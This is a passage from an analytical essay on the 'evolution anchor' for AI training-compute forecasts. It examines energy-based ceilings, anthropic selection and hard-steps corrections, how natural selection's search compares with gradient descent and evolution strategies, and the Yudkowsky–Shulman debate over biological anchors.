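| Real systems use much more energy than Landauer's limit | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution | 2 to 3 |
| All four together | 10 to 13 |

These deductions leave between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is about 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The total would be 10^46 if every deduction were at its smallest, and 10^43 if every deduction were at its largest. Erdil chose a figure towards the upper end because it was meant as a ceiling, and described it as "sufficiently big to be safe".

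The deduction for temperature follows directly from the formula, but the number of erasures per FLOP depends on the circuit. *AI timelines on the precipice* calculates that a simple circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers performs 409 logical operations, which is within Erdil's range. Floating-point addition needs some further steps and multiplication needs considerably more, so a higher number might be fairer.

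Erdil's deduction of four to five orders of magnitude for inefficiency agrees well with the human brain's inefficiency. A brain runs on 15 to 20 watts, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks what's the benefit of a brain*. At 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. Landauer's limit for 100 to 1,000 bit erasures at 300 kelvins is between 3 × 10^-19 and 3 × 10^-18 joules, so the brain uses roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum.

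A commenter on Erdil's post objected that the bare limit is the wrong standard for a brain. A switch needs about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules to work reliably, which is more than fifty times the limit at 300 kelvins. Brains and computers also consist largely of wiring, and signals lose energy along it. On this view, brains may be close to the best any practical machine could do. Erdil replied that the ceiling was deliberately loose, because a loose ceiling is easier to defend for a physical process that nobody understands well. The correction would be about five orders of magnitude, which the 10^45 figure already included.

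The share of energy that served evolution is the least certain of the four. Photosynthesis stores very roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, which would justify deducting three orders of magnitude. Nervous systems use only a small part of that stored energy. Even in humans, the brain uses only about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and that share is unusually high. Erdil's ceiling is therefore probably far above the amount of computation that nervous systems performed.

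### Checking the lower ceilings

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the upper bound. They spent about ten hours a week on the problem for two months, as part of a mentorship programme, and later posted a summary as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked. They reasoned that a human brain does more computation per joule than Earth does on average, since most sunlight isn't used to process information. If so, converting all of Earth's energy into FLOP at the brain's efficiency should overestimate the computation and so give a safe upper bound.

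Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy per FLOP. It calculates the energy per FLOP both from the brain's power and from the whole body's food energy. The second figure is about five times the first. They report ceilings of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, both below Cotra's 10^41, and suggest that readers who accept the method might adopt the lower one.

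These results do not follow from the inputs in their text. Earth absorbs 4 × 10^24 joules a year, or 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their ceiling. Using a body's 100 watts instead of the brain's 20 gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt mention that about half of the sunlight is reflected or absorbed in the air, but accounting for this would only halve the total. Applying Erdil's larger deduction for energy that has nothing to do with evolution would reduce the 2 × 10^47 to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45. This is close to Erdil's own answer because Erdil's allowance for inefficiency already brings the calculation to about the efficiency of a brain.

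Ahuja and Schmidt may have left the billion years out of their calculation. Besides the ceilings, they give best guesses, including 9 × 10^37 FLOP at the brain's efficiency. At 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that would take about 1.7 × 10^24 joules, which is less than half of what Earth absorbs in a single year. The ceilings also fit this explanation. If a brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, one year of sunlight would power 2 × 10^40 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 4 × 10^39 at the body's. The printed ceilings are only three or four times as high. This is a reconstruction, and the text does not give enough of the inputs to confirm it.

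The energy available to life gives no reason to lower Cotra's estimate. At the brain's efficiency, performing all 10^41 FLOP in her estimate would take about 2 × 10^27 joules. Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in 500 years, and nervous systems have existed for more than a million times that long.

### Which total answers which question

| Method | Total, in FLOP | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
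| Count nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | What nervous systems performed, or a rerun in which the environment is almost free |
| Convert Earth's energy (Erdil) | 10^45 | A ceiling on what nervous systems performed |
| Count how cells copy and use DNA (Mahoney) | 10^50 | What cells performed, in simpler operations than FLOP |
| Give every worm a Minecraft machine | 5 × 10^48 | A rerun with separate surroundings for each animal |
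| Simulate atoms (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 | A rerun in molecular detail |

How much computation evolution performed depends on what we count as computation. Ahuja and Schmidt were unsure whether to include processes such as decay, extinction or the loss of genes from a population. Erdil's energy ceiling applies only to the kind of computation that brains do, not to everything living things do with information. Even if life had used all the sunlight of the past three billion years, Mahoney's total would require cells to perform more than a hundred times as many operations per joule as a brain performs FLOP. This is quite possible, because cells' operations are much simpler. The Santa Fe Institute estimates that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers do, even when all incoming sunlight counts as its energy supply.

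Earth's energy also doesn't cap the computation needed to rerun evolution, because a simulation may use more energy than the process it imitates. Simulating atoms is an extreme case. Even a computer that worked exactly at Landauer's limit at 300 kelvins and needed only 100 erasures per FLOP would use about 3 × 10^41 joules to perform 10^60 FLOP, some 70 million times the energy of the sunlight that Earth absorbs in a billion years.

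A rerun might also take much less computation than the original if it began with animals that already had large brains. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* estimates that a thousand generations of 10,000 individuals would take between 10^31 and 10^35 FLOP. A million generations of a billion individuals, meant to represent the evolution of mammals, would take between 10^39 and 10^43. The low figures correspond to 10^24 FLOP per life, as in the lifetime anchor before Cotra's adjustments. Simulating surroundings at video-game quality would add little to these totals, but engineers would first need a brain design to start from.

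A forecast of training computation should count the computation needed to rerun evolution, because engineers would have to simulate the environment that nature supplied. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 is therefore an upper bound only if huge numbers of small animals could have evolved in a fairly crude, shared world, or if engineers could do without those animals.

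## Correcting for the fact that we exist only where intelligence evolved

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the computation done by nervous systems on one planet, Earth. Treating this figure as an upper bound assumes that the same amount of computation would probably produce intelligence again. But even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, everyone who asks how hard it is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this selection effect, Earth's history may understate how much computation a rerun of evolution would need.

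### An example with two hypotheses

Suppose that animals with nervous systems evolve on 10^12 planets and perform 10^41 FLOP on each. Human-level intelligence is either easy or hard to evolve from that point, and the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that intelligence evolves on one of these planets | Nearly 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Planets where it evolves | About 10^12 | About 1,000 |
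| Observers who find that it evolved on their own planet | All | All |
| Average computation per success, in FLOP | 10^41 | 10^50 |

Under both hypotheses, anyone who checks whether intelligence evolved on their own planet is certain to find that it did. The evolution of intelligence on Earth would have favoured the easy hypothesis by a billion to one if someone had first picked Earth at random from the 10^12 planets and then watched it happen.

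Under the hard hypothesis, engineers would need a billion reruns of evolution on average. Even a forecaster who gave that hypothesis a 1 per cent probability would calculate an average requirement of 10^48 FLOP, although the median would stay at 10^41 FLOP.

The correction depends only on the chance of getting from the first neurons to human intelligence, because engineers start with artificial neural networks and don't have to repeat the origin of life or the evolution of complex cells. Suppose nervous systems appear on one in a hundred million planets with life, and intelligence evolves on a tenth of those, or one in a billion overall. Engineers would then need about ten reruns instead of a billion, and the total would rise only to 10^42.

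This reasoning assumes that artificial networks capture whatever was difficult to evolve about neurons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so their evolution could have been extremely unlikely. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they might still leave out something important.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

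Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom compared the two leading rules:

- The self-sampling assumption tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all humans or all intelligent beings that evolved.
- The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses under which many observers exist.

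To show how the rules differ, they imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. Under self-sampling, people who don't yet know their room numbers should think heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then learns that their room is one of the first ten should put the probability of heads at 100/101, because those rooms would hold everyone after heads but only 1 per cent of people after tails.

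Under self-indication, people who don't know their room numbers should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. If they then learn that their room is one of the first ten, they should think heads and tails equally likely.

In the planets example, self-sampling leaves the two hypotheses equally likely, while self-indication makes easy evolution a billion times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's version of hard evolution is far more extreme, with intelligence evolving on one planet in 10^1000. Self-indication would rule out that version even if other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

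Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, even under self-indication, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. If intelligence evolved very easily, it would usually appear early in a planet's life, and few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years. Advanced civilisations might also run simulations of people like us. Once there were enough civilisations to use most of the available resources, additional ones would add few observers like us.

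They were reluctant to settle the question with self-indication because it leads to strange conclusions. For example, anyone who gives any probability at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it exists. They therefore also asked what the history of life shows under self-sampling alone. The useful evidence comes from events that did not have to happen for us to exist. Suppose that echolocation evolves either on every planet with observers or on 1 per cent of them. Finding it in bats on Earth raises the odds of the first possibility over the second a hundredfold, because people could have existed without it.

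### Animals that became intelligent independently

The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human lineage. Biologists use the term convergent evolution when lineages independently evolve a similar ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and nematodes also descend from it. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools.

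Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the crow family, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from the human line about 100 million years ago, use tools and may be about as intelligent as the great apes. These cases are evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly complex brain, a step that makes up a large part of what Cotra's total covers.

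The evidence would be weaker if the resemblance were superficial. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods don't extend easily to other tasks. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could not have developed much further. The lineages could also share an earlier piece of luck. Eyes evolved many times, but all depend on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the same ancestor may have made intelligence possible in all its descendants.

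Shared luck could also have come later. If other land animals couldn't evolve larger brains until an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, then elephants, crows and humans all owe their intelligence to the same accident. Octopuses would then be better evidence, because the asteroid probably affected sea life differently.

The largest gap in the evidence is between these animals and people, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The absence of other such species may be only weak evidence of how difficult the last stage was, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction, and researchers still debate whether they drove out the Neanderthals (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*).

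### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. Nothing obvious connects the two periods. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should expect to be on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, so it evolves on very few planets, and usually late.

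Carter explained this with hard steps, which are necessary transitions so improbable that each would take longer on average than the planet's habitable lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's analogy for how hard steps look in hindsight. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hardest locks took nearly the same time, although their average times differ by up to a factor of a hundred. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

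The mathematics is short. Let *T* be the habitable lifetime, and suppose that *n* hard steps must happen in order, with small constant chances per year of λ₁ to λₙ. The chance of completing all of them is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × *T*^n / *n*!

On the planets that succeed, the steps are spread out like *n* points placed at random between 0 and *T*, regardless of how likely each step is. They divide the lifetime into *n* + 1 periods of equal average length, including the period after the last step. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) therefore gives the expected time of step *m* as *mT*/(*n* + 1).

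The number of hard steps should thus be roughly the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, which suggests about four hard steps. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for much longer, so he favoured one or two.

Under the same model, Earth's timing is evidence against a large number of hard steps. The chance that the last of *n* steps comes as early as it did on Earth is (4.5/5.6)^n, which is 22 per cent for seven steps, about 1 per cent for twenty, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom also inferred that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from chimpanzees'.

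However, we cannot tell from timing how hard each step was, and some kinds of bad luck do not affect timing at all. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, nervous systems evolve quickly but are usually of a kind that can never support human-level intelligence. If the first kind to appear fills every niche, a better one never gets a chance to evolve. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, while those that did would have ordinary histories. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though they can abandon a design more easily than evolution can.

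### Putting a number on the correction

Erdil worried that the selection effect could make the evolution anchor useless, because in an infinite universe the chance of intelligence evolving on any given planet could be arbitrarily small. When a commenter suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky on Earth, Erdil replied that the absence of visible aliens points to good luck somewhere.

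Hanson's model uses that absence to estimate how rarely "grabby" civilisations arise. These civilisations spread at great speed and visibly change the space they control. In the discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil took the model to imply that one such civilisation begins per 10^20 or so planets over ten billion years, a chance of about 10^-20 per planet. Multiplying Cotra's total by 10^20 would give 10^61 FLOP, even more than simulating every atom would take on Meandering Moose's figures.

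Erdil argued that the multiplication is far too pessimistic. Under the hard-steps formula, the chance of success grows as *T*^n, so one longer search helps much more than many separate searches of the original length. With ten hard steps, a search a hundred times as long raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20. With *n* hard steps, the correction for the same factor is about 20/*n* orders of magnitude.

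| Hard steps | Correction, in orders of magnitude | Corrected total, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5 × 10^42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the increase could be up to six orders of magnitude, which would bring Cotra's total to 10^47 FLOP. They also report that Hanson estimated about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. An increase of six orders of magnitude is therefore close to what the pessimistic end of that range, twelve steps, would give. The central estimate of six steps would give only about three orders of magnitude.

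The figures in the table are for steps that are all equally hard. If one step accounted for most of the improbability, engineers would have to search for it almost as long as if it were the only step. The figures are therefore the smallest corrections consistent with a chance of 10^-20. We can't tell from timing whether the true correction is larger, because the timing would look the same whether the steps were hard or extremely hard.

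However, 10^-20 is the chance that a lifeless planet produces a civilisation visible across space. It includes steps before the first neurons, which engineers can skip, and any obstacles still ahead of humanity. The estimate also depends on which rule we use to reason from our existence. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and his co-authors implicitly relied on self-sampling, while others have applied self-indication to the same question. Self-indication tends to favour explanations in which intelligence is common but rarely spreads through space, and these would require a smaller correction.

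Erdil also described a case that needs no correction. If the abilities that matter all arose in the last ten million years, they arose too quickly to include a hard step, since hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart. With four hard steps, the chance that a given wait between steps is six million years or less is about 0.4 per cent. In a later reply under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil estimated that the transition from apes to humans could be a hard step only if there had been around a hundred hard steps, which would still be some 55 million years apart on average.

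This argument is weaker than it seems, because the wait for a step begins when its prerequisites are in place. The wait for the last step was very short if only an ape could have taken it, but it may have lasted hundreds of millions of years if any animal with a fairly large brain could have. This is why Shulman and Bostrom could rule out two recent hard steps but could not rule out one, which would be enough to make the correction large.

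### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether human evolution involved any hard steps. They examined the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But other instances may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first may have prevented later ones.

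An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence that something evolved twice could be lost. Biologists long thought that complex cells had permanently incorporated free-living photosynthetic bacteria only once, over a billion years ago, in the lineage that led to plants. *Paulinella*'s ancestors did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, no one would recognise their fossils as a separate case.

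Mills and colleagues explain our late arrival by the slow accumulation of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history, so intelligence may have evolved fairly soon after it became possible. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not as a disproof of it.

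If they are right, Erdil's correction for hard steps disappears. Earth's size, chemistry or distance from the Sun may still have been unusually favorable, but that would matter little to engineers, who can choose the conditions in a simulation and don't have to wait for oxygen to accumulate.

Hanson replied in the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?* that any one of these transitions might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if such delays were spaced fairly evenly and also matched the time Earth has left. The delays also would not explain why the universe looks empty. Explaining that would require some other very unlikely event, perhaps one still ahead of us.

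Watson combines the two views, accepting hard steps but arguing that long delays followed some of them while the planet changed. Oxygen took about half a billion years to build up after photosynthesis began to produce it, and complex cells took over a billion years to give rise to animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of delay from both Earth's age and its habitable lifetime lowers the ratio of elapsed to remaining time from about four to 2.7. Watson estimates that there were two or three hard steps.

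Erdil's formula would give a correction of seven to ten orders of magnitude for so few steps. But Watson's best candidates for hard steps are photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, which both came long before the first neurons. If those were the only hard steps, the estimate would need no correction. The size of the correction therefore depends less on how many hard steps there were than on whether any of them came after nervous systems evolved.

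In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the two great obstacles in evolution were the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. For example, cells read their genes with molecular machinery that the genes describe, so the two had to develop together. The proposal is a conjecture, and the researchers do not say how improbable either transition was.

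Even if language was a hard step in evolution, it may not be one for AI. A simulation that started with worms would have to run until some animal invented language, whereas engineers who train a model on human writing start with a language that people have already developed.

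## Adjusting for how engineers' methods compare with natural selection

Even if luck played no part in Earth's history, 10^41 FLOP might not be enough for engineers, because they might search less efficiently than natural selection did. The argument that this total is an upper bound has four premises:

1. Natural selection needed about 10^41 FLOP to produce human intelligence.
2. Intelligence of that kind is enough for transformative AI.
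3. Engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection.
4. The designs that engineers search include at least one that works.

If all four premises are true, a training run of 10^41 FLOP should succeed. Simulated environments and the selection effect could each raise the figure in the first premise, but the rest of the argument would still apply to the higher figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt note that the argument assumes human-level intelligence is enough for transformative AI. This assumption seems fairly safe. Evolution produced babies, who have to learn before they can work, but running a simulated brain to age 32 would add only about 10^24 FLOP. The simulated person would also have to learn what people have discovered since the Stone Age, and most of that is in books.

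Cotra thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. She could see a case for 25 per cent, but not for 50 per cent or more. Her estimate was low mainly because she thought natural selection was an inefficient way to search.

### How efficiently natural selection searches

Food and space determine how many animals are alive, and Cotra argued that the resulting populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. A rough calculation with her figure of 10^21 nematodes supports this. Each letter of a nematode's DNA has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of mutating each generation. If the worms are split evenly among a million species, each species has 10^15 members. Nearly every possible single-letter change then occurs hundreds of thousands of times per generation, though an engineer would need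 to test each one only a few times.

The extra worms are of some use, because some improvements need two changes at once. Two particular changes occur together in about one worm in 10^18, so a species with 10^15 members would produce the combination about once in a thousand generations, while a small population might never produce it.

Cotra's other main reason was that reproduction is a noisy test of ability. An animal with a slightly better brain may still drown or starve. Under the standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation that gives an animal 3 per cent more offspring has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise, it disappears by chance while still rare.

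Mutations that do spread take many generations to reach the whole population. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the average number as 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the mutation's fitness advantage. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, roughly the number of people in hunter-gatherer times. At 25 years per generation, that is about 70,000 years.

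Natural selection may also have favoured intelligence only weakly for most of this time. In a published discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman cited claims that the correlation between intelligence and job performance is about 0.6 for scientists and doctors but 0.2 for simple manual work. He suggested that the link between intelligence and success might be weaker still for animals without hands, such as killer whales, and that the benefit might be four to ten times smaller. Engineers could instead select directly for the ability they want.

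In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay calculated how quickly selection can add information to a genome. In his model, the population doubles in each generation and only the fitter half survives. If all new variation comes from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction raises this to about √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits, because shuffling the parents' genes produces children who differ more in fitness.

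The human genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, so the limit for sexual reproduction would be roughly 77,000 bits per generation. Real populations gain less, because the model assumes that each gene affects fitness separately and that selection is error-free. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) derives a more general limit, which equals the population size multiplied by a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. Larger populations can therefore gain information faster, but the limits per animal and per FLOP stay the same.

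Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does, because each word that a language model predicts during training yields an adjustment for every parameter, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. An animal's death does not indicate which of its genes contributed to it.

Cotra also pointed out that models had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than it took for these abilities to evolve. Training the StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP. By one of her estimates, our ancestors together performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so they did that much computation in a thirtieth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish.

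This comparison favors AlphaStar, which can play only one game, while evolution also had to produce bodies that could survive. But even if human intelligence took a trillion times as much computation to find as skill at StarCraft, it would take 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolutionary total.

### Comparing evolutionary methods with gradients

Early attempts to imitate evolution on computers achieved little by comparison. In 2018, Yampolskiy found no case in which an evolutionary algorithm had written, from scratch and without help, a program that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour. One system took 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200 to write one that printed "I love all humans". These experiments show that evolutionary search is slow, but they used a tiny fraction of 10^41 FLOP, so they don't show what it could achieve with that much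 computation.

Newer work uses evolution strategies, which adjust the parameters of a neural network without calculating gradients. The program makes *N* copies of a model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original:

new parameters = old parameters + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *Z*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

Here *ε*ᵢ is the noise added to copy *i*, *Z*ᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy's score is above or below the average, and α sets the step size. The update moves the model towards noise that improved the score and away from noise that lowered it.

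*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this method to pretrained large language models. In each trial, the program adds noise generated from a random seed to the model's parameters, scores the model, then regenerates the noise from the same seed to restore the original parameters. This means it doesn't have to store a separate copy of the model for each trial.

Evolution strategies can do as well as gradient-based methods. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has a model answer the same question several times and then trains it to make the better answers more likely. The two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the models in different ways.

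This doesn't mean that evolution strategies could replace gradient descent from the start. Gradient descent had already produced a model that could write and reason, and fine-tuning may need only a fairly small change to the parameters to improve it.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a harder test, in which researchers used a method called EGGROLL to train a very small language model from scratch. The model had six layers, predicted text one character at a time, used only 8-bit integers, and fitted on a single graphics processor. Training worked much better with large populations than with a population of two, even when both used the same text.

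Large populations help because random noise is an inefficient way to find out which parameters to change. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that, for a table of parameters with *m* rows and *n* columns, the variance of the estimated gradient is proportional to *mn* + 1. Averaging over *k* trials divides the variance by *k*.

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 17 million parameters, so it would take about 17 million trials to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. EGGROLL runs the model twice per trial, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted, so this would take about 34 million runs. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate gradients, gives the exact gradient for the same data with about as much computation as three runs. By this measure, backpropagation is roughly ten million times as efficient.

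EGGROLL builds the noise for the whole table from two short lists of random numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns. For the table above, it needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 17 million, and the variance rises by 0.1 per cent. But this doesn't reduce the number of trials.

The factor of ten million exaggerates the difference in practice, because training can make progress with very noisy steps. Noisier steps usually have to be smaller, though, so training needs more of them. Gradients have the greatest advantage on tasks where the model gets feedback on every word, and a smaller one where it gets only one score for a long attempt. GRPO has to estimate which parts of an answer contributed to its score, which may be why evolution strategies can match it.

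This matters because the evolution anchor is meant for cases where a model has to learn to learn over long episodes. In such training, gradients might improve on natural selection by much less than they do in ordinary language modelling. Engineers are still unlikely to do worse than natural selection, because they could run an evolutionary algorithm with smaller populations and cleaner tests if gradients proved useless.

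### Whether engineers would search the right designs

An efficient search will still fail if none of the available designs works. Lin's main objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* is that natural selection seems to have searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to specify that space. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, Lin gives three examples of how brains differ from artificial networks:

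- Signals in a brain travel both forwards and backwards through a complicated network, and some theories of intelligence depend on the interaction between the two.
- The rules by which a brain's state changes from one moment to the next seem more complicated.
- A brain's structure changes during an animal's life, while engineers usually fix a network's structure before training.

Gradient descent does not solve this problem, because it usually adjusts the parameters of a design that engineers have already chosen. Natural selection can also change the design itself, for example by adding a new type of cell or connecting two parts of the brain. It can do this without a gradient, as long as offspring differ from their parents.

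Lin suggested estimating the number of possible brains and then calculating how much computation various algorithms would need to search them. Trying every possibility would give an upper bound too large to be useful, because a genome of 6 × 10^9 bits has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible sequences. A useful estimate would have to account for how selection builds on partial successes, which neither Lin nor Ahuja and Schmidt quantified.

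A commenter on *A review of the Bio Anchors report* wrote that engineers could fail by leaving out the one kind of design that works, or by allowing so many designs that even 10^44 FLOP would not be enough to find it. The commenter read Lin as putting the probability of such a failure at about 50 per cent and Cotra as putting it at about 10 per cent. The commenter thought even 5 per cent was generous, given AI's progress so far, and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions.

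Engineers usually deal with large search spaces by narrowing them. Google Research's *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018) describes using an evolutionary algorithm to design networks that classify images. The first experiments started from simple networks and ran without expert help, but the algorithm built its networks from components that experts had invented over many years, such as convolutions, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image. The researchers then restricted the search further to make it more manageable.

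Steven Byrnes makes a related argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can.) Byrnes expects people to design most of the learning algorithm themselves and to use automated search mainly to choose its settings. If so, human research would replace much of natural selection's trial and error, and a count of training FLOP does not include that research.

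Narrowing the search by hand could make training require far less computation than evolution did, but it also weakens the guarantee that the search will succeed, because researchers might exclude the designs that matter. The success of language models since 2020 is evidence that their designs were at least a good place to search, but doesn't prove that those designs can do everything a brain can.

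### Yudkowsky's objection and Shulman's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejects estimating AI's needs from what biology used. He argues that the amount of computation needed to build an AI depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, so better understanding might reduce the requirement from an enormous computer to a modest one.

On this view, a forecast needs three estimates: how much computing power will be available, how quickly knowledge will improve, and how much computation is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from past trends. Yudkowsky thought they knew almost nothing about the third, and that this alone made the forecast worthless.

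Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an analogy to energy. Computers use energy very differently from brains, so nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, the power of a human brain. He argued that computers will also use computation very differently from brains.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives reasons why machines could need less computation than brains. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises in half a second must take at most about 100 sequential steps. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast one, because in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. Computers are also more precise than brains, and imitating an imprecise device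 with a precise one takes fewer operations than the reverse.

These arguments show that biology's consumption is a poor guide to the minimum a machine would need. They do less to undermine its use as an upper bound, since a better method would only reduce the requirement. However, evolution's 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound for engineers only if they can carry out a search at least as good as evolution's. Similarly, brains prove that 20 watts is physically enough for human intelligence, but this doesn't help engineers who don't know how to build a brain.

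Shulman replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that forecasters should focus mostly on computing power, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also leads to better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments and develop methods that work best on large computers. He added that new algorithms tend to work badly on old hardware, which suggests that researchers often find algorithms once computers can make use of them.

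Other commenters tested this idea against examples. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computation would let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computation improves its performance, and that new algorithms often help mainly by extending this range. On a small computer, the old and new algorithms might perform about equally well.

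Chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano reported a comparison with Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have cut the cost of the computation needed to win by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But old algorithms could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, which suggests algorithms mattered more for reaching that standard. Another commenter noted that Stockfish, a modern program, beats older programs even on quite old computers, if they have enough memory to load it.

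Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers some support for Shulman's view. It reports that much of the measured improvement in efficiency may come from a few algorithmic changes that help more as training runs get larger. It also reports that better data may explain most of the progress in software, a possibility that fits neither side's account very well.

By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI had not undergone the kind of fundamental change Yudkowsky expected. Progress had mostly been smooth enough to measure as an increase in effective computation. This is good evidence for using computation to forecast AI, but it does not show that Cotra took the right quantities from biology.

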